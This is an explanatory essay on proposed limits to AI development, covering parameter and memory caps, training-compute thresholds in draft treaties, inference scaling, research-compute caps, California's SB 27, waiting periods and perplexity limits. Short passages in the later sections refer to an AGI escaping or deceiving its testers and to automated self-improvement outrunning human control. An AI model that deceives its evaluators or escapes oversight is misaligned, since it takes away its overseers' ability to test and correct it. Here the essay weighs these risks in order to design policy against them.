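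The gain from looping may be larger on hard mathematics than the loss formula suggests. In *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), the looped model with 2.6 billion parameters scored 26.7 per cent on a 2026 mathematics contest, compared with 3.3 per cent for an ordinary model with 4 billion. The looped model used 2.6 times as much compute per token. The two models also had different reinforcement learning, so looping may not explain the whole difference.

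A model can also keep some of its knowledge outside the main network. Cheng and colleagues built Engram, a large table of stored vectors. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into addresses in the table. The model fetches the entries at those addresses, and a small gate sets how much weight they get. The model looks up only a few entries per token, so the table can grow without adding compute.

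Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model that included such a table with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size and compute. The table added 3.4 points on MMLU and 5.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. But it could not replace the network, because reasoning suffered when the table took most of the idle parameters. The best results came from giving it about a fifth to a quarter of them.

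Engram's entries are parameters in the legal sense, because training sets them. The table in *Memory Grafting* (2026) is harder to classify, because its entries are internal states copied from another, already trained model, and training never changes them. A model of about 0.9 billion parameters gained the most when the entries came from a model with 35 billion. A cap that counted only trained numbers would miss this table. If the cap counted all stored numbers instead, its drafters would need a reason to exempt search engines and databases.

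A parameter cap does not stop a developer from getting better results out of the same model by having it reason for longer. A developer can also have many models divide up a problem and check each other's work. A thousand copies of one model contain no more distinct parameters than a single copy. If the models differ, the law has to say when they count as one system. A rule that added up the parameters of every model used to produce an answer would also cover ordinary business software that uses several small models.

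### Limits on memory

The nearest substitute that governments could enforce is a limit on hardware memory, because a model normally has to fit in the fast memory attached to its AI chips to run at a useful speed. One reply to *Cap Model Size* proposed limiting the size of graphics chips that can be sold without restriction. The post's writer agreed that this would be easier to enforce, but thought it would burden people who only want to train simple models and would not really cap model size. A developer can connect many small chips to run a large model.

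A limit on connected groups of chips deals with that problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing speed or more chip memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 640 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 1.28 trillion at 8 bits or 2.56 trillion at 4 bits, if the chips store nothing else. Training takes several times more memory per parameter, because the chips must also hold the corrections to each one.

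The memory limit is meant to stop people from secretly training a large model across many small clusters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explains that limited memory caps the size of the model, so an evader has to overtrain a small one to get the same performance, which takes more compute, as in the worked example. The extra compute makes secret training slower and easier to notice.

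The limit would do much less to stop people from running large models. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that the best open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits within the limit. Barnett adds that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The treaty also leaves ordinary computer memory unrestricted. When Cheng and colleagues moved an Engram table of 100 billion parameters into ordinary memory, the model slowed by less than 3 per cent.

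### Why most proposals count compute

The EU moved from parameters to compute in applying its AI Act. A recital of the Act suggests that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned this into a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

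The Commission chose compute because it combines parameters and data in one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. It called compute an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) adds that compute is easier to quantify than the other inputs to AI development. Parameters still have a minor role in the Act. They come first in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission considers when it classifies a model as a systemic risk (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*).

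One advantage of limiting parameters instead of compute is that an inspector with a copy of a finished model can count its parameters, but cannot tell from the file how much compute was used to train it.

For dense models, though, a low compute cap makes a parameter cap almost redundant. At 20 tokens per parameter, the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 91 billion parameters. Developers could build a larger one, but the compute cap would prevent them from training it on enough data to make it worthwhile, so a separate cap at 200 billion parameters would change little.

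A parameter cap would have some effect if the compute limit were higher. At 10^26 FLOP, the best model size is about 910 billion parameters. By the refitted formula, a developer restricted to 200 billion parameters would get the same loss as an unrestricted one with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cap would have the same effect as cutting the compute limit by 60 per cent. A government could set the lower compute limit instead, and would then not have to define a parameter.

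## Limits on training compute

Training compute combines parameters and data in one number. A government can also know it before a run begins, whereas a test score exists only after somebody has built the model. Developers have to reserve and pay for the chips, so they work out the total in advance.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists several other advantages of compute thresholds. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Training costs rise with compute, so a threshold mainly affects companies that can afford to comply. A developer that keeps its methods fixed can't cut compute without making its model worse, but it may be able to lower the model's benchmark score without losing much ability.

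Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. More compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, lower error usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability usually means greater risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

### The proposed limits

Proposed limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, by Miotti and the researcher Akash Wasil, would forbid AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, as would the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI. Anthony Aguirre proposes 10^27 in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also lists a limit of 10^25 from a paper by Ananthi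 Al Ramiah and colleagues, and one of 10^27 from *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and others.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |
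| MIRI, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | none |

At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and a run of 10^27 costs about $700 million. The lower limit would therefore restrict universities and small companies, while only a few of the richest companies could afford to reach the higher one.

Miotti and Wasil's treaty has the widest ban. It would prohibit anyone, military or civilian, from developing, possessing or using an AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and the treaty would require their owners to shut them down. It would also ban AGI and superintelligence outright, however little compute they took. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such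 as risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would review the thresholds at least once a year.

Aguirre would limit the total compute behind a model's output, including the compute used to run it. Aguirre would also limit any running system to 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This speed limit is loose, since a single system could run a million cooperating copies of a trillion-parameter model, each writing 50 tokens per second, without exceeding it.

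These numbers are high because Aguirre chose them to prevent superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is quite low. To discourage AGI, he would rely on licensing and on strict legal liability for systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality.

### The MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft is the most detailed of these proposals. What a developer may do depends on the size of the run:

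- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body can inspect the model during training and pause the run if its abilities look worrying.
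- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the body grants an exemption, for example for self-driving cars, medical technology or safety tests.
- Models that already exist stay legal, including those above the limit. Any further training of them counts as post-training, which may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.

The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* keeps the original thresholds.

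The limit is below the training compute of the best models of 2025 and of some near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for setting it this low. MIRI would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can measure a model's capability until the model exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, and scaling laws don't help much because they predict error rather than ability and assume that methods and data stay the same.

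MIRI argues that this uncertainty calls for a low limit, because a limit that is too low wastes useful technology, while one that is too high could end in catastrophe. It compares the situation to driving in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the driver should brake. The 2025 models also seemed close to some dangerous abilities. MIRI expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, while the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. After two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as one of 9 × 10^24 FLOP using the older methods, which is more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

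This is a good argument for caution, but not for 10^24 FLOP in particular. That number rests on a judgement that models trained at that scale with 2025 methods were not dangerous. MIRI says that adopting its thresholds would mean "taking a gamble" that they are too low for anyone to build superintelligence. Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the major naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, although those negotiators knew what a battleship could do.

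The exemption for existing models matters more the longer an agreement takes. An agreement signed in 2025 would have exempted models that struggled with long tasks, whereas today's models often finish a day's programming work. Scher and colleagues recognise that if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive measures.

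### How long an unmonitored cluster would need

MIRI's draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s from monitoring because it considers them too slow to reach the limit. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they do 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so 10^24 operations would take 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days.

In the notes to the draft treaty, the two-year figure is based on chips processing 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so the run would take the same time as one on 16-bit numbers at full speed without a pause, which no real training run achieves. At half speed on 16-bit numbers, it would take four years. The treaty measures a chip's capacity by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it handles, so on newer chips built for 4-bit numbers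 the time would fall to one year, if developers can train well at that precision.

The same cluster would need only 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit for post-training. Small clusters are therefore too slow to train the new large models that are banned, but a patient group could use one to exceed the limit on improving an existing model.

### What counts toward the total

Developers often refine a model that somebody else released, or train a new one on text that another model generated. The training compute attributed to a model therefore depends on which steps the law counts.

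Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe only this stage, that refinement usually adds about 1 per cent to the compute, and that recounting every refined version would burden many small developers. They accept that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten to allow for this. Their 1 per cent figure predates OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI announced that model with a chart showing that its mathematics scores rose with more compute spent on reinforcement learning. A rule that counted only pre-training would now leave out a main source of progress.

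The MIRI draft's limits cover reinforcement learning and any other process that adjusts a model's parameters. But its definitions apply the limits to each run and don't specify whether compute from successive runs is added together. Ten rounds of post-training at 10^23 FLOP each would total 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, so in practice much would depend on their judgement.

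Training compute is hardest to count when a model learns from another model. The strictest proposed rule would count every computation in a model's causal history since September 2021. This would include the training of any model it was built from, any model that wrote part of its training data, and the earlier models those depended on in the same ways. A developer could avoid this accounting by starting from random numbers and using only data that provably existed before that date.

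Suppose a company has a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It spends 10^22 FLOP having the model write lessons, then trains a new, smaller model on them with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler's rule counts only the 9 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the new model. The European Commission's rule adds the compute used to write the lessons, for a total of 9.1 × 10^23. The causal-history rule also adds the compute used to train the original model, which brings the total to over 10^26. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow the new model under the first two rules, but under the third its total would be about 100 times the cap.

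The causal-history rule fits the purpose of a cap best, because a new model may inherit much of the ability of an older model used to make it. But the rule would be very hard to apply. Much of the text on the web since 2022 comes from chatbots, and training on a single page of it would add the chatbot's entire training compute to the new model's total. In practice, developers would have to either use old data or keep complete records of where their data came from.

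The proposals also differ in how they account for numerical precision. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a literal reader could argue that it doesn't cover the 16-bit and 8-bit operations that developers use in training. The causal-history proposal gives each format a weight, from 0.7 for a 4-bit multiplication to 1.33 for a 64-bit one. MIRI's rule of taking the higher of two counts avoids the gap in the 2023 treaty without a table of weights.

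Whatever the rule, regulators currently depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check a reported compute figure or find out whether a company has disclosed all the relevant training runs.

### Does the case for reporting thresholds support a ban?

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that they are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and longer prompts make a model more capable while adding little or nothing to its training compute. Governments have never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over another number, and researchers have a poor record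 of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

Hooker's examples include Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare parameters rather than compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, another small model Hooker cites, on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, not far below MIRI's limit. Hooker also had a stake in the question. Cohere, which made Aya 23, drew on the essay in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper for lawmakers that identifies Hooker as head of the company's research lab.

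Other parts of the critique apply more strongly to a ban than to a reporting rule. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute. A model that serves many languages needs more than one that serves a single language, so it would perform worse under the same limit. Biological models need much less. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for them. One model used six times that much compute but did not seem any more dangerous than its predecessors. As with a limit on parameters, a law would also have to say when several models count as one system.

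Heim and Koessler think Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They think compute should only be used to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine what the developer has to do. Flagging a harmless model does little damage in this system, because the company can show that the model is harmless and drop the precautions.

This defence doesn't extend to a ban at 10^24 FLOP. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should be paired with mild requirements and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds, and a ban is the strictest requirement. In 2024 they described a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as very cautious even for a reporting rule. They are more open to firm rules at a threshold so high that only a handful of rich companies reach it. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, which no model had reached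 when he proposed it, comes closer to meeting that condition.

MIRI answers that a filter followed by tests works only if developers can safely build and hold the model during testing. They can do this with a new chatbot, but if an AGI might escape or deceive its testers, the tests come too late, and a crude measure known in advance is better than an accurate one available only afterwards. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous an untested model is inside the laboratory, and only partly about how well compute predicts ability. MIRI also pairs its limit with restrictions on research, which are meant to stop the relationship between compute and ability from shifting as Hooker describes.

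Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. If used to trigger scrutiny, this would keep the list of covered models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. But a percentile can't serve as a cap, because some models will always be above it, however safe or dangerous the whole group is.

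### Running a model for longer

A cap on training compute assumes that a model's ability is more or less settled once training ends. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that longer reasoning after training has made this untrue. Earlier research suggested that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

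effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as adding 0.7 to the exponent of the training compute, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). The model would be legal under the MIRI agreement but would roughly match a model at Aguirre's limit.

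The extra inference for a single answer takes little compute. A model of the best size for 10^24 FLOP of training has about 91 billion parameters and uses about 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. If a normal answer has 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as much inference is 10 million tokens, or 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 at half its peak speed could do that in about an hour.

Adding inference to the count would change almost nothing, because 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP is about two millionths of the training compute. Aguirre's limit on total compute does include inference, but it would not restrict this model. To cover such a model, a law would have to give inference far more weight than training, or restrict how people use their models. Ord sees the second option as a different and harder kind of regulation, since existing rules target dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them. One possible compromise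 is a lower training threshold for models trained to make use of long reasoning, though Ord thinks this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing threshold regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to inference.

Ord's example is probably too favourable to small models. The rule of thumb comes partly from experiments with board games, and extra inference helps most with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Most methods of using extra inference also reach a plateau, and Ord doubts that anyone could make good use of 100,000 times the normal inference compute with a model at the level of GPT-4. But the plateaus have been coming later, and OpenAI's o3 kept improving with 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected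 that enhancements after training would not let a model skip several generations, but the rapid gains since reasoning models appeared make that expectation less reliable.

A cap on training compute might still be useful if it led developers to rely more on inference compute. An AGI that needs 100 times as much inference compute per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. Ord suggests that the first such systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they were widely used.

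That advantage disappears if developers use long reasoning to train the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned this way. It started from random play and searched through possible moves to find better ones than its network would have picked alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, which made the next search stronger, and repeated the cycle. Within three days the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network alone, without search, could play at about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks a similar cycle might work for language models, though it could stall early or work only in fields such as mathematics.

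Whether a cap would stop such a cycle depends on the counting rule. Heim and Koessler's rule would not count it, because it happens after pre-training. MIRI's definition of training explicitly includes repeated self-play, so the cycle would fall under the limit of 10^23 FLOP for existing models. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters, generating a token and then training on it takes about 8 × 10^11 operations, so the limit allows about 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million practice attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If Larsen and colleagues are right that post-training alone could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, the safety of MIRI's agreement depends on whether 12.5 million attempts are enough to do so.

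## Limits on research compute and on measured performance

A cap on the size of a training run does not restrict most of an AI company's computing. Epoch AI estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went into research and experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Companies now also run AI agents that write research code and carry out experiments. A company with a million H100s running at half their peak speed could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP every 34 minutes. If the law limited only single runs, all of these would be legal, and the company could learn from each one how to get more out of the next.

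In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. To make it possible to slow this research, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune covered the statement in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026).

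The statement asks for the means to slow down but does not call for a slowdown. Its signatories argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved. Over the next five months, researchers, executives and legislators proposed several such tools.

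### A cap on the share of compute used for research

A week after the statement, the AI Futures Project published its first ideas in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of all work in the safety share, with few exceptions, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety work. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

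In November, two members of the group proposed a ceiling on capabilities research instead. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, define this as all research compute that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, data preparation, training, and AI agents working on any of these. The process has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person or agent that started it, and the code and data involved.
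2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human judgement.
3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. It also describes some 30 randomly chosen projects that it has classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

An illustrative company, before and after a cap of about 20 per cent, might divide its compute like this:

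| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the conversations | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This design avoids some of the counting problems of a training-compute cap. A regulator does not have to decide whether ten rounds of post-training are one run or ten, or whether several models make up a single system, because all the compute counts toward the same allowance.

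Some research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen's definition counts this as capabilities research, but they admit that the definition is not crisp and has many edge cases. They worry most about companies misclassifying research or doing it on computers not covered by the disclosure, because companies can do both without telling an outright lie. Auditors also cannot read some customers' conversations, because those customers' contracts forbid the company to store them.

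Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic version of their audit would not withstand a company determined to cheat, though they think further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent. They also want companies to publish the figures where misreporting has legal consequences, first in the safety plans that California's SB 53 already requires and later in the companies' financial disclosures.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also does not limit the amount. If the company in the example expanded its total compute to 3.2 times its original level, 20 per cent of the new total would equal the 64 per cent of the old total that it used for capabilities research. A government that wanted to hold research compute constant would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit.

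In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They would use that year to put a more durable agreement in place. They say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

### California's SB 27

Within weeks, a California bill proposed a similar cap. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature has not yet voted on it. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the session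 begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months before the bill's main limits would start on 1 April.

The bill has two such limits, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe in detail:

- **A cap on research compute.** A developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents.
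- **A waiting period.** For a set time after a frontier model's parameters last changed, its developer could train it further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use it to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to materially improve how frontier models are designed or trained.

The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank, so nobody can yet say how strict it would be. Both limits would apply only to "very large" developers, those that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum share of compute for safety, or limit the pace of progress in other ways. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would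 adjust the caps every quarter.

The most detailed criticism of the bill in its first days came from Lifland and colleagues, who support it and have advised the Secure AI Project on it. They think one exemption could undo much of the bill's effect. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with models just below that threshold. Such models could still be large. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP is enough to train a dense model with about 290 billion parameters, and a million H100s could train it in under six hours.

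Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the line. They think a new model below it could probably already outperform the older, larger models that would be allowed after a wait of several months. This assumes very fast progress. If methods improved threefold a year, as MIRI assumed when it set its own limit, it would take about two years to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Recent progress at OpenAI may well be faster than that, but the exemption is a serious loophole only if that progress comes from methods and data rather than from larger runs.

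Their other objections concern enforcement. Developers would report their compute use monthly, but independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose whichever method of counting operations and assigning chips to research gave the lowest share. The $1 billion test counts only spending on research with models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might escape the cap by shifting that spending to smaller models. A start-up could also use a large developer's newest model for AI research during the waiting period and sell the results back to that developer.

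The attorney general could seek court orders, as well as fines for each day of a violation. The maximum daily fine would be $1 million or a percentage of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves this percentage blank too. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions, fines of $1 million a day might cost less than complying.

### Waiting periods and Amodei's "speed limit"

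A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which each AI model helps build the next. A company that takes six months to develop each new model can use its older models for research during a 60-day wait and lose little. But if each model could build its successor in ten days, and each step required the previous model, the same wait would lengthen the cycle from ten days to 70. Lifland and colleagues see SB 27's cap and waiting period as complementary because the cap slows research immediately, while the wait matters more after AI has taken over the research.

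Amodei proposed such a wait a week before Becker introduced the bill. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

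Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's passage on the speed limit. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data. He considers "full RSI" dangerous, by which he means future models that could each build a successor without any human involvement or understanding. The proposed law would draw a line between the two by barring a company, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially.

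Amodei's rule is narrower in one respect than California's SB 27, which restarts the waiting period whenever a frontier model's parameters change. Amodei's rule applies only to models that are significantly better, and somebody has to decide which ones are. A company could release a series of modest improvements and argue that none of them qualified. SB 27 avoids that argument, but a company that updates its models constantly would have to freeze a version and wait out the period before using it for research.

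Anthropic has started with a shorter period. It will wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable, and describes this as an experiment. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks, though its other research continued. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) uses the same image as MIRI of a driver in fog near a cliff, and likens the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

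Lifland welcomes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier. But a waiting period doesn't limit how many copies of an older model a company may run, so it will no longer prevent automated research once older models can do AI research by themselves.

### Limits on perplexity

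A different approach is to limit how good a model may become, whatever compute or methods went into it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed measuring this with perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen before. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

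L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^L

L, also called log-perplexity, is the loss from the scaling formula for parameters and data. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its own source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 reached about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these values correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. They can be compared only with scores on the same code.

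Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it. Developers now monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects this method to become less reliable, so one possible condition is that developers find a replacement for it.

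A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a FLOP limit because more efficient ways of learning to predict text do not weaken it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point from a writer at METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The developer can also track the loss throughout a training run and stop as it approaches the limit, whereas many tests of ability are informative only later in training.

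Pachocki named four problems with the measure, which Larsen and colleagues list in their analysis.

**Comparison between companies.** Companies split text into tokens differently. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other 1.5, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. That gap is nearly as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove the gap.

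**Log-perplexity is not directly linked to dangerous abilities.** A regulator cannot tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model can hack into a power station or deceive its testers. Someone still has to test for those abilities and then decide which log-perplexity is too low to allow.

**Progress outside pretraining.** A limit on perplexity does not cover the gains from post-training or from longer reasoning.

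Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss comes from text that can't be predicted, so a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 could be most of the remaining improvement or only a small part of it.

Larsen and colleagues think the first problem is easy to solve, because an independent body could prepare a shared set of test text. The second and fourth affect when to impose a limit, and Larsen and colleagues believe the time has already come. They add a problem of their own, that a company could make a capable model look worse than it is. For example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any test text containing a Z, yet it could still do almost any job. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, or train its models to predict something other than the next token.

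To catch these, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal hidden ability. Larsen and colleagues also object that better methods would accumulate unused under the limit, and would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend. Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had complied.

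Legislators have also considered limits on capability, without committing to one measure. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the federal government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested measuring growth with an index such as Epoch AI's, with some of the tests kept private so that companies could not train their models on them.

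### Objections from industry and politics

Some of the resistance comes from people, such as Amodei, who accept that AI is moving too fast. He rejects a halt or pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He is less convinced than Lifland by caps on research compute, and favours blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

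Amodei's approach would let a company with strong safeguards keep going, while a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike. But under his approach officials would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for them to do so without constant dispute. A cap set as a percentage of compute is cruder but leaves less to argue about.

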